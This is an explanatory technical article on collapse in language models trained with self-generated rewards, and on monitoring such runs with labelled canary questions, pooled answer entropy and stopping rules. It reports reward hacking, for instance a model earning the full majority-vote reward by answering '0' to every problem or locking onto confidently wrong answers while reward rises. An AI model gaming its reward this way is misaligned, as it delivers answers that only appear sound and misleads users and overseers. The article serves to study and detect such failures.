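# Measuring collapse in language models trained on consistency or self-generated signals

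## Training without labels and the ways it can collapse

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and it answers a question by drawing one continuation from that distribution. Developers often improve an already trained model with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question, a scoring rule gives each answer a number, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring answers more probable. In mathematics and programming, the score is usually a verified reward, computed by comparing the answer with a reference or by running the code. Reference answers are expensive, and they get scarcer as questions get harder, so several groups have tried training on questions alone with a self-generated reward, a score computed from the model's own outputs or probabilities. Consistency training rewards a model for answers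 that agree with each other.

Training without labels can work well, at least for a while. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate on three held-out competition sets as the base model (the model before training). On two of the three training sets, this peak matched the one reached by training with reference answers. Label-free training can also work without most of the majority answers being right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that label-free methods recover most of the gain from training on true answers, even though the base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard competition problems.

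With longer training, though, accuracy can fall while the reward holds steady or keeps rising. In this failure, called collapse, the model loses correct or distinct answers, and the reward doesn't show it.

### One training step

Shafayat and colleagues draw 16 questions per step and sample 32 answers to each. They extract the final answer from every sample, find the most frequent one, and give a reward of 1 to the samples that end in it and 0 to the rest. Then they update the model along the policy gradient,

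$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad A(y)=r(y)-\bar r,$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to question $x$, and $\bar r$ is the average reward for that question. The weight $A$ is the advantage. A response that scores above average becomes more probable, and one that scores below average becomes less so.

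A popular variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). With a majority-vote reward, if the vote share $v$ is the fraction of samples that give the most frequent answer, each agreeing sample gets the advantage $\sqrt{(1-v)/v}$ and each dissenting one $-\sqrt{v/(1-v)}$. If five of eight samples agree, these are 0.77 and −1.29. If seven of eight agree, they are 0.38 and −2.65, and the whole penalty falls on the one dissenting sample. *JURY-RL* (2026) attributes the brittleness of majority voting to this asymmetry, because a stronger consensus means a larger penalty for each sample that deviates from it. Dissenters also become rarer, however, so their combined effect on the model shrinks as $v$ nears 1, and a unanimous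 group produces no update at all. Still, a correct answer that appears only as an occasional dissenter gets a large penalty each time it is sampled.

### The rewards themselves

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts self-generated rewards into two families. One is based on comparing whole answers across samples, and the other on the model's confidence at each token (a word or piece of a word). Four of these rewards cover most of the published work. In the formulas, $n$ is the number of samples, $T$ the length of the response in tokens, $p_t$ the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, and $U$ the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

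| Reward | Formula for a response $y$ | Highest when |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer of $y$ is the most frequent one, otherwise 0 | all samples end in the same answer |
| Meaning cluster | (samples with the same meaning as $y$) $/\,n$ | all samples mean the same |
| Self-certainty | $\frac1T\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,p_t)$ | each $p_t$ is as far from uniform as possible |
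| Token entropy | $-\frac1T\sum_t H(p_t)$, with $H(p)=-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$ | each next token is certain |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. The meaning-cluster reward is a soft version of the majority vote. An answer shared by a quarter of the samples gets a reward of 0.25, whereas the majority vote would give it 0. Self-certainty and token entropy can be computed from a single sample.

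If a model puts probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15 on a question's four options, eight samples might split 4, 2, 1, 1. Majority voting then gives the options rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, while the cluster reward gives them 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If the answer is a single token and only these four options count, the entropy is 1.24 nats (a uniform guess would have 1.39) and the self-certainty is 0.14. All of these numbers are the same whether the first or the second option is correct. Yang and colleagues make the general point that neither low entropy nor a high probability for the whole response amounts to a probability of being correct, unless someone has calibrated it against something outside the model.

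### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues analyse repeated training on a majority-vote reward, one question at a time. They find that the model converges to putting all probability on the answer it already favoured, a process known as sharpening.

They begin with the standard objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a reference model, where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. For a fixed reward the best possible model has a closed form: multiply the old probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale. Since the majority-vote reward is 1 or 0, every response that ends in the majority answer gains a factor $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling and every other response gains nothing. If the majority answer had total probability $p$, it would move to

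$$p^{*}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}.$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a majority answer that starts at probability 0.5 rises to 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98 over four updates.

A real gradient step covers only part of that distance. He and colleagues write the step as $p_{k+1}=p_k+\eta_k(p^{*}_{k+1}-p_k)$, with an efficiency $\eta_k$ between 0 and 1, and then follow what is left over, $\varepsilon_k=1-p_k$. Once $\varepsilon_k$ is small,

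$$\varepsilon_{k+1}\approx\varepsilon_k\big(1-\eta_k(1-e^{-1/\beta})\big),$$

so the probability of all other answers together shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. This is the geometric convergence in the theorem. The theorem as stated gives the factor as $e^{-1/\beta}$, but the proof supports that value only for $\eta_k=1$, where every update reaches its optimum. With $\beta=1$ and an efficiency of 0.1 the factor is 0.94 and not 0.37, which means that nobody can read the time of lock-in off $\beta$ alone.

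In the limit, the majority answer has probability 1. The responses that end in that answer keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model, so the model can still reach it through many different lines of reasoning.

The derivation resets the reference model to the current model at every step. A penalty tied permanently to the base model would instead halt the process, at 0.73 in the example with $\beta=1$. In practice this offers little protection, because the coefficients in use are tiny. He and colleagues tried 0.005, for which the odds could still grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, and it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Their default runs have no penalty, so for those runs $\beta$ appears only in the proof and is not a training setting.

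### The two assumptions

The theorem assumes a stable majority (the most frequent answer in the first round stays the most frequent in every later one) and effective learning (each update raises that answer's probability). The second assumption is milder, but the proof needs a slightly stronger version of it, in which the efficiency $\eta_k$ stays above some fixed positive number. Otherwise, the gains could keep shrinking and the probability could stall at, say, 0.7.

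He and colleagues checked both on four problems from MATH-500, a set of competition questions, training on one problem at a time for 50 steps. The majority answers began with between 7% and 15% of the probability and ended with 98.5% or more, and no majority changed. But they drew 1,024 samples per step to remove noise from the vote, while their ordinary runs use eight. On the four-option question above, a vote of eight samples picks the most likely answer only about 77% of the time, compared with roughly 97% for 32 samples. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves a similar convergence result using the expected value of the vote instead of the sampled vote, and acknowledges that the theorem does not cover the noisy process.

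Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, study that noisy process directly. When two answers start close together, the runner-up can win a few early votes, and after that the reward widens its lead. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own parameter, they show that for small steps the runner-up wins with probability close to

$$\Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{g}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{s}}\right),$$

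where $g$ is the initial gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, $s$ the step size, $\bar\sigma$ the accumulated noise of the votes and $\Phi^{c}$ the upper tail of the normal distribution. Larger steps mean more upsets. In a real network an update to one answer also shifts the others, and this can tilt the race towards either leader.

They then trained models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on ten-option exam questions. When a model was trained on 64 questions together, the answer it initially favoured won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when it was trained on each question alone. The stable-majority assumption therefore failed on about a third of the questions, in a sample that deliberately excluded those on which the model was already nearly certain. Once an answer had reached 95%, however, further training never changed the leading answer on any of the 1,792 questions where this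 happened. These experiments covered only single-token answers without written reasoning, and they leave open whether the same holds for longer answers. The results still suggest correcting the theorem to say that each question locks into its *early* favourite, which is usually but not always the base model's favourite. In this locked majority, the model keeps a separate answer for each question with near certainty, whether or not that answer is right.

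The case is weaker for the other rewards. He and colleagues offer a proof sketch for most of them and say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. But they have some direct evidence from a confidence reward. They trained on each of 25 problems separately, and the model's most probable response switched between right and wrong on only three.

### When questions pull on each other

The theorem treats each question as if it had its own model, so it does not by itself predict that a model will give the same answer to every question. Yet doing so is the easiest way to earn the reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving an identical response to every input is an optimal policy under majority voting, and they found that after collapse their model gave nearly the same final answer whatever the problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example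 of a model that earns the full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how training can lead a model to give the same answer to every question. He and colleagues had observed that runs on 128 questions or fewer stayed stable while runs on 512 or more went wrong. In Ding's model each question has two possible answers, and the preference between them is $z_i=u_i+\lambda v$, where $u_i$ is specific to question $i$, $v$ is shared by all questions, like a general bias towards one option, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared part. With $N$ questions, each $u_i$ receives $1/N$ of the training signal, whereas $v$ receives the signal from every question. While the model is still undecided on the questions, any small shared bias grows. Each question on which the model becomes confident damps this growth, so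 sharpening eventually stops it, but sharpening takes longer with more questions. Past a critical number of questions, the shared bias grows so large that every question ends on the same answer. In one simulation, where the initially preferred answer to each question had a probability of 0.62, the critical number was about 536.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the network type behind language models, to compare sums of digits. A version built so that it could not have a shared direction never collapsed, and adding one back caused collapse. These results are good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the forecast. Ding briefly trained each network with labels and measured it before starting the label-free training. Predictions from those measurements fell on the correct side of the line in 71% of cases, and one configuration that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of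 42 runs.

In the most useful result for anyone monitoring a run, Ding added a bonus for keeping the pooled answers balanced between the two options. The bonus prevented the constant solution, and the network's answers became confident and balanced. But they followed some pattern in its own features that had nothing to do with the task, and accuracy fell to chance.

A pattern of that kind can track a real property of the question, even if it is the wrong one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests methods that extract labels from a model without supervision. This differs from reinforcement learning but relies on similar internal regularities. On LIAR, a dataset of political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts, the prompt asked whether each statement was correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statement's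 political leaning better than its truth. Such errors may also be more durable than scattered ones. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that inconsistent errors on different questions cancel in the gradient of a batch. If so, errors that share a cause would not cancel, though this is an inference that Hwang and colleagues did not test.

### The comparison with image models

Image researchers encountered a version of this problem earlier. In joint-embedding training, a network turns two altered copies of the same picture into vectors and learns to make the vectors agree. It can achieve perfect agreement by giving every picture the same vector, which is complete collapse. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) shows that a milder failure remains even when training pushes the vectors of different pictures apart. In a trained network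 with 128-dimensional vectors, some directions carried no variation, so the vectors filled only a lower-dimensional subspace. This is dimensional collapse, which *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes as redundancy between the dimensions. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) adds a soft form, in which every direction still shows some variation but a few hold nearly all of it, and measures it by effective rank, roughly the number of directions in real use. The basic argument also applies to language models, since an objective that rewards only agreement has a constant solution, and ruling out that solution does not rule out partial failures. The geometry applies less well because a majority vote compares final answers, not vectors. A language model could therefore give one answer to everything while its hidden states, the vectors inside the network, remain varied. The vote also has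 no term that pushes different questions apart. And a model with a locked majority gives many different answers across questions, so it need not look low-dimensional.

### One exam, four end states

In an invented example, an exam has 100 questions with four options each, and the correct answers are split evenly, with 25 at each of A, B, C and D. On each question, the base model gives its most probable answer a probability of 0.5. That answer is right on 60 questions. On the other 40, which have no topic in common, the right answer has a probability of 0.2 and the remaining two options have 0.15 each. Training on a self-generated reward could leave the model in any of four states. In all four, it gives a single answer to each question with probability 1.

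| End state | What the model answers | Right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSTANT | A, whatever the question | 25% | every question whose key is B, C or D |
| LOCKED | the base model's favourite for each question | 60% | 40 unrelated questions |
| WRONG-RULE | the popular answer | 60% | exactly the 40 questions about common misconceptions |
| SOUND | mostly the correct answer | 95% | 5 questions |

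In the last three states the answers are spread evenly over the four options.

The sharpening theorem predicts LOCKED, which would look like a success. A single sample from the base model is right 38% of the time (60 questions at 0.5 and 40 at 0.2), so accuracy rises by 22 points even though the model's favourite answer to every question stays the same. On the 40 questions, the right answer used to appear in about one in five samples and now never appears. The theorem does not explain SOUND, because training would have to change at least 35 wrong favourites. WRONG-RULE also requires changed favourites, since its errors fall on a different set of questions from the base model's.

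In all four states, the majority-vote reward is 1 and the entropy of the answer is 0. Counting how often the model picks each letter identifies CONSTANT, but the other three states each give 25 of every letter. Because the answers in those three are equally certain and equally balanced, no label-free measure of agreement, confidence or balance on the finished model can tell them apart.

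## Before training: setting aside labelled canaries

To tell those end states apart, a developer needs some questions with trusted answers. These questions are called canaries, and the developer uses them only to monitor training, never to compute a reward. Privacy researchers and benchmark designers use the same word for a random string planted in a document, which a model can reproduce only if it has memorised the text. In a label-free run, canaries are ordinary questions, and the developer checks whether the model answers them correctly.

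### What to fix before the first update

Every later score needs a comparison with the base model, so the developer keeps a frozen copy of it and stores its sampled answers to each canary. The sampling settings also need to stay fixed, including the temperature $\tau$. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales, so a temperature below 1 favours likely tokens. In the invented exam, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 would raise the probability of the base model's most likely answer from 50% to 67%, and the model's single-sample accuracy from 38% to 46%. A developer who tested the base model at 1 and the trained model at 0.6 would wrongly attribute those 8 points to training.

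Published evaluations differ in sample count and temperature. He et al. score their models on 32 samples per question at a temperature of 0.6, although the votes in their training use eight samples at a temperature of 1. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* uses 64 samples at a temperature of 1. Either choice is defensible, but the scores aren't comparable.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) gives a good example of a fixed evaluation procedure. They evaluate every model and checkpoint with the same temperature, number of samples, random seed, length limit (4,608 tokens) and rules for extracting the final answer. They train the model by self-distillation rather than reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of the model reads a solution that reached the majority answer, and the model in training learns to match the copy's token probabilities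 without seeing that solution.

The rules for extracting answers are easy to overlook. In the majority-vote run of *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the share of responses with an extractable answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20, while the accuracy of the majority answer stayed flat. If the scoring program drops the other responses, accuracy at step 20 is measured on a more selective sample than at step 8. It is safer to count missing answers as wrong and record their share separately.

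### How many canaries

The standard error of accuracy measured on $n$ randomly chosen canaries is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the accuracy. With 200 canaries and 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval is about ±7 points. Sampling more answers per question can reduce the error somewhat, but the error from the choice of questions remains.

Detecting rare damage requires a different calculation. Suppose training locks 2.5% of the questions in the pool onto wrong answers. The chance that $n$ random canaries include none of these questions is $0.975^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n=119$, so 119 canaries give a 95% chance of including at least one. One affected question changes the average by at most 0.8 points, well below the standard error of 4.5 points for a set of that size, so the developer has to look at the canaries one by one. A single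 bad canary doesn't establish a pattern, and a 95% chance of including at least five affected questions requires about 365 canaries.

Comparisons with the base model can be much more precise than these figures suggest, because both models answer the same questions. Suppose the base model's majority answer is right on 120 of 200 canaries, and a later checkpoint gets 14 of those wrong but 4 others right. Accuracy has fallen by 5 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the difference would have a standard error of 4.9 points, and the drop could easily be noise. With shared questions, only the 18 whose result changed are evidence about the direction of the change. If losses and gains were equally likely, there would be a 1.5% chance of at least 14 losses among those 18.

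Pairing also narrows the interval on real data. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the majority answer on the 500 problems of MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%. The paired 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.5 to 4.7 points. An unpaired interval would run from roughly −3 to +8 points, so it could not rule out no change.

All of this applies to a single check. A developer who checks every 25 steps makes 20 checks in 500 steps. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, a healthy run has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Real checks share their canaries, and neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the actual figure is lower, but it is hard to know in advance by how much. Dividing the 5% by the number of checks keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% whatever the correlation. At the resulting 0.25% per check,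 14 losses against 4 gains no longer triggers an alarm, and with 18 changed questions it takes 16 losses.

With a strict threshold and the noise in this example, a true drop must reach about 8 points before a single check has an 80% chance of catching it. A reasonable compromise is to keep a lenient threshold and, when it triggers, test both models on a reserve set of canaries that nobody has looked at yet.

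### One set inside the training pool, one outside

A developer can label some questions in the training pool and still train the model on them with the self-generated reward, or keep the labelled questions out of the pool. An experiment by He and colleagues shows why a run needs both kinds of canary.

In one experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter base model was trained with a majority-vote reward on 32 problems, chosen from about 17,000 competition problems because the model's majority answer over 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. In a few early steps, one or two of the eight-sample votes still produced the right answer. After 100 steps none did, and the reward was converging. Accuracy nevertheless rose on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two sets of competition problems outside the pool. A developer with canaries only from outside the training set would have seen this improvement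 and missed that the majority answer to every training question was now wrong. If all the canaries had come from the training set, the same run would have looked like a complete failure.

He and colleagues attribute this to local overfitting, in which the model memorises particular answers because there are so few questions, and its general behaviour barely changes. In their ordinary runs, the model's divergence from the base model was about half as large after training on 32 questions as after training on 512. They also trained the model on each of six problems for which its highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and its answers to two untrained problems went from wrong to right. But those two were favourable cases, because the model's answers to both had also gone from wrong to right when it trained on them directly.

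Local overfitting explains why the damage stays small, but not why wrong labels should *help* on other questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* proposes that, because all questions share the same parameters, a question's answer changes mostly because of the other questions in the batch. With 64 to 128 questions per batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. In the first training batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. According to a first-order estimate, the update from the whole batch still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them.

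Whether wrong labels do harm then depends on how their errors add up. The paper splits the majority-vote update into a part along the update that true labels would give, $G_{\mathrm{gold}}$, and a perpendicular part $E_\perp$. The first part only changes the size of the step, while the second sends the model in a different direction. Let $R$ be the length of $E_\perp$ relative to $G_{\mathrm{gold}}$. If a fraction $q$ of the $B$ questions in a batch have a wrong majority, then

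$$R^2=q\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(qB-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical lengths of one question's error and of its true-label gradient. The average alignment between different questions' errors is $\rho_e$, and between their true-label gradients it is $\rho_g$. If the errors share no direction, $\rho_e$ is 0 and $R$ shrinks towards 0 as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If they do share a direction, $R$ levels off at $q\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, however large the batch.

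On a 4-billion-parameter model, majority-voting errors were about as unaligned as those of a random reward, while the true-label gradients were 30 to 60 times more aligned. A second test, on a smaller model, varied the structure of the errors. Flipping 20% of the true rewards at random did not change the expected direction of the update. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, cut the cosine with the true direction to 0.29, and at 31% the cosine was negative. This is direct evidence that errors with a common cause don't cancel, which was only an inference in the work on noisy votes.

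The model also improved on questions outside the pool. Of the 66 hard problems on which the base model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps of majority-vote training, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Of the base model's correct majority answers, 4.4% became wrong, which is below the resampling rate.

This account fits the rise on AIME and AMC in the 32-question experiment. It is also consistent with the failure on the training questions, because the same 32 questions return at every step and the small push each gives towards its own wrong answer can accumulate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* says that label-free training should do worse when questions are repeated, but its training runs used 256 questions per step, so applying its results to a 32-question run is an extrapolation. The paper also acknowledges that Qwen models,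 the family used in both papers' training runs, can improve even from rewards unrelated to correctness. Some of the rise on AIME may therefore have nothing to do with the votes, and a control run with a random reward would help to settle that.

Inside canaries can also make a run look better than it is. As a baseline, Gkountouras and colleagues trained a model with verified rewards on 83 competition questions. After 180 steps, accuracy had risen by 13.6 points on those questions, but by only 7.2, 3.7 and 0.3 points on three outside sets.

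The developer should draw the inside canaries at random from the pool, have them labelled by people who haven't seen the model's answers, and store the labels where the reward code can't read them. The developer should also check the outside set for near-copies of training questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* checked its 134 hard test problems against the training data and found one word-for-word match and two heavy overlaps. Dropping all three left the repair rate within its original interval.

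### When to stop

A fixed number of steps is a poor stopping rule because collapse times vary so much. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. He et al. saw an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model fail by step 40, while their 1.7-billion-parameter model lasted around 1,000 steps under the most stable settings they found.

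Labelled questions work better. In the May 2025 version of their paper, Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of their hardest training set, about 174 questions, and stopped training at the step where accuracy on these questions peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best at that step, and all the held-out sets peaked at nearly the same step, so any of them would have worked for choosing when to stop.

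This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one training set, and the collapse was large and affected every test set at once. A set of 174 questions is big enough to detect a collapse like that. We don't know from this result whether early stopping can catch damage to a small share of the questions, and the sample-size calculation above suggests that the average over a set of this size would miss it.

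The rule also has to specify what each checkpoint's accuracy is compared with. A rule that triggers only when accuracy falls below the base model's would let the run lose its entire gain first. Comparing with the best earlier checkpoint avoids this, but the best of many noisy readings is usually too high. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best reading exceeds the true accuracy by 3.7 points on average, and the next reading will usually look like a decline. One fix is to use half of the canaries to choose the best checkpoint and the other half to compare later checkpoints with it.

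### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. also use collapse as a measurement. They train a model with a majority-vote reward and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is how often the self-generated reward agrees with the reward based on a reference answer. They call this step the Model Collapse Step and propose using it to choose a base model. They argue that a model that takes longer to collapse when trained without labels will gain more from training with verified rewards.

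They tested the idea on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. They measured how much each model's accuracy on AIME 2024 improved after one training pass through 17,000 problems with verified rewards. Models that took longer to collapse gained more. The step at which a model collapsed predicted its gain at least as well as a common alternative, the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 (pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples solves a question).

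The test takes fairly little compute. With settings that speed up collapse, the seven models lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, 662 in total. At 32 questions per step, eight responses per question and 7,000 tokens per response, that makes 1.19 billion tokens. Full training of all seven with verified rewards would take 6.66 billion, 5.6 times as many. However, the correlation is weaker evidence than seven models might suggest, because the step counts form two clusters, one below 25 and one above 110. A single difference between the weak group and the strong group could produce much of the correlation.

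As He and colleagues define it, the measure needs ground-truth labels, because nobody can compute reward accuracy without reference answers. They say that it needs none, but that is true only of the reward. A developer could estimate the collapse step from inside canaries. If the two rewards disagree on one sampled response to each of 300 random canaries, reward accuracy is below 1% with 95% confidence. This estimate is impossible on a pool that nobody can label. A label-free substitute, such as the step at which one answer becomes the model's response to most questions, might rank the models the same way, but someone would have to test that against the actual gains.

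The measure is also poor at detecting collapse during a training run. In the invented exam, LOCKED and WRONG-RULE each have a reward accuracy of 60%, and even CONSTANT has 25%, so none of the three would ever cross the 1% line. He and colleagues list robustness to multiple-choice questions as an advantage of the measure, but the exam suggests that this holds only when the *training* questions have open answers, so that a constant answer is almost always wrong.

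### Canaries as a form of supervision

Once a developer stops a run because of its canary scores, the labels have influenced the final model. One such decision has little influence, since choosing among 20 checkpoints conveys at most $\log_2 20\approx4.3$ bits of information about the labels. But developers also choose learning rates, batch sizes and rewards, and they repeat runs that went badly. For example, He et al. tuned four settings across five kinds of self-generated reward. If canary scores guide all of these choices, the developer can still accurately say that the reward used no labels, but not that the model was trained without them.

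Gkountouras and colleagues handle this better than most by choosing their learning rates on separate development questions and keeping them fixed for every reported benchmark, so the reported scores aren't inflated by tuning on the benchmarks. But they presumably used reference answers to the development questions to choose the learning rate for their label-free method, so a developer with no labels couldn't repeat the procedure.

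Choosing a checkpoint by its canary score also biases that score upward, because the chosen checkpoint scored highest partly by chance. A fair final score needs another set that nobody has used for stopping or tuning. If a developer finds that the model has locked onto a wrong answer to an inside canary and removes similar questions from the pool, that canary has also influenced training and can no longer show whether the removal worked on questions that nobody checked.

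A fair baseline for a run that uses 200 labels for monitoring is a run that uses the same 200 labels for something else, such as verified rewards for those questions. Comparing the monitored run only with the base model doesn't account for the labels it used.

### Easy canaries and questions nobody can label

Developers most want label-free training for questions that are hard to label. Trusted labels are easiest to get for easy questions, so the canaries will often be easier than the questions that training is meant for.

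Easy canaries are still useful for detecting failures that affect every question, like the general collapse that Shafayat and colleagues caught, because a model that starts giving the same answer to every problem will fail the easy ones too. Good scores on easy canaries are much weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong. When Gkountouras and colleagues broke down their results by question, the gains were largest where the base model's majority answer was right but held with little confidence, near zero where the samples already agreed almost completely, and negative where the majority was confidently wrong. Easy canaries mostly have a correct, near-unanimous majority, so their scores may hardly change while harder questions get worse. Shafayat and colleagues also found that training on only the easiest third of their problems delayed collapse considerably, which is another sign that easy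 questions are the least at risk.

In the invented exam, suppose the developer could get trusted labels only for the 60 questions that WRONG-RULE answers correctly, because on the 40 about common misconceptions the labellers shared the misconceptions or disagreed about the answers. WRONG-RULE would then score 100% on the canaries, and SOUND couldn't score higher.

Vote share allows a partial correction because the developer can compute it for the whole pool without labels. Suppose that 90% of 200 canaries have a vote share above 0.8 under the base model, but only half of the pool does. If training leaves accuracy unchanged on these confident questions and lowers it by 10 points on the others, the canaries show an average loss of 1 point. Weighting the canaries to match the pool gives a loss of 5 points. That estimate rests on only 20 canaries with a low vote share, so it is better to oversample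 such questions from the start than to reweight afterwards.

Weighting can't separate questions the model gets confidently right from those it gets confidently wrong, because both have a high vote share. If the labelled questions are mostly of the first kind and the unlabelled ones mostly of the second, the weighted estimate will be wrong too. Some hard questions have reliable answers. A developer can multiply two large primes and ask the model for the factors, or ask it to forecast an event whose outcome became known only after its training data ends. These canaries test whether the model still works on difficult material. They reveal less about errors that arise because people can't judge the answer. To detect such an error, the developer needs canaries chosen to expose the particular wrong rule behind it.

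## Checking for constant answers and degenerate text

A developer can detect two kinds of collapse without labels. The model may give the same answer to every question, or its text may break down into fragments or repetition. Majority voting already requires many sampled answers at every step (512 in the runs of Shafayat and colleagues), so counting those answers and measuring the text takes almost no extra compute.

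### The entropy of pooled answers

Suppose a developer collects the model's answers to many questions and ignores which answer belongs to which question. If $\bar p(a)$ is the share of answer $a$ in this pool, the pooled answer entropy is

$$H_{\text{pool}}=-\sum_a \bar p(a)\log_2\bar p(a).$$

Pooled entropy, computed over the answers to all questions together, is 0 bits when every answer is the same and 2 bits when four options are equally common. To get the entropy within questions, the developer computes the entropy of the samples for each question and averages the results. Pooled entropy minus entropy within questions is the mutual information between question and answer, which measures how much the answer depends on the question.

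The table below gives the numbers for the invented exam. The base model's numbers depend on the assumption that its less likely options are also spread evenly across the four letters.

| Model | Entropy within questions | Pooled entropy | Share of commonest answer | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.79 bits | about 2 bits | about 25% | 38% |
| CONSTANT | 0 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| LOCKED | 0 | 2 bits | 25% | 60% |
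| WRONG-RULE | 0 | 2 bits | 25% | 60% |
| SOUND | 0 | 2 bits | 25% | 95% |

Pooled entropy stays at about 2 bits unless different questions start to share an answer.

A pooled entropy of 0 proves that the answers no longer depend on the question. It also limits accuracy. If $k(a)$ is the share of questions whose correct answer is $a$, then

$$\text{accuracy}\le\sum_a\min\big(\bar p(a),\,k(a)\big),$$

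because the model can't be right with answer $a$ more often than it gives $a$, or more often than $a$ is correct. With 25 correct answers at each letter, CONSTANT can't score above 25%. A developer who shuffled the options before training can apply this limit without knowing a single correct answer.

A pooled entropy of 2 bits rules out the constant solution, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate. A model that chose its letter from the length of the question could also reach 2 bits and be right only 25% of the time.

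Pooled entropy also changes little in a partial collapse. Suppose the model starts answering A to 20 of the 100 questions in LOCKED, five from each letter. The share of A rises from 25% to 40%, but the pooled entropy only drops from 2 bits to 1.92, so it's worth plotting the share of the most common answer as well. Both measures need enough questions to be reliable. The 512 answers in one of Shafayat and colleagues' steps come from only 16 questions, and if the samples for each question mostly agree, a share of 25% has a standard error of about 11 points. Pooling 20 steps reduces the standard error to about 2.4 points.

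When questions have open answers, counting distinct answers is a simple alternative. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the number of distinct final answers per batch while training on 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy collapsed as this number fell rapidly, and eventually the model gave the same answer across whole batches and from one batch to the next.

A raw count of distinct answers can give a false alarm, though, because ordinary sharpening lowers it too. With 32 questions and eight samples each, a base model might give 150 distinct answers, while a model that had settled on one answer per question would give at most 32. Counting only the majority answer to each question avoids most of this problem, because sharpening alone barely changes that count. The developer should still compare it with the base model's count on the same questions, since many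 mathematics problems share answers such as 0 and 1.

### Accuracy falls while the reward rises

He and colleagues give the most detailed account of how such a run develops. They used a majority-vote reward to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. Early in training, when tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, the model matched or exceeded one trained with reference answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy and reward accuracy fell.

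He et al. then varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the penalty for moving away from the base model and the number of samples per question. The model eventually degraded under nearly all settings. When they combined the most stable choices, it still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. They suggest that the pattern may be a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem.

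Other groups have found the same pattern. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the accuracy of the majority answer fell sharply when three Qwen models, of up to 8 billion parameters, were trained by majority vote on the MATH dataset. Ye and colleagues saw several models improve early and then decline steeply. The evidence that long runs tend to collapse is fairly strong, but most of it comes from mathematics and from Qwen models. It also doesn't show that every run must collapse, since He and colleagues found stable runs on small sets of questions.

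In the runs of Shafayat and colleagues, the collapse was abrupt. The training reward and the divergence from the base model both jumped at about the time test accuracy began to fall. A developer can plot both without labels, and a sudden jump in either is a good reason to run the canaries immediately. The jump gives little early warning, though, because accuracy is already falling by then.

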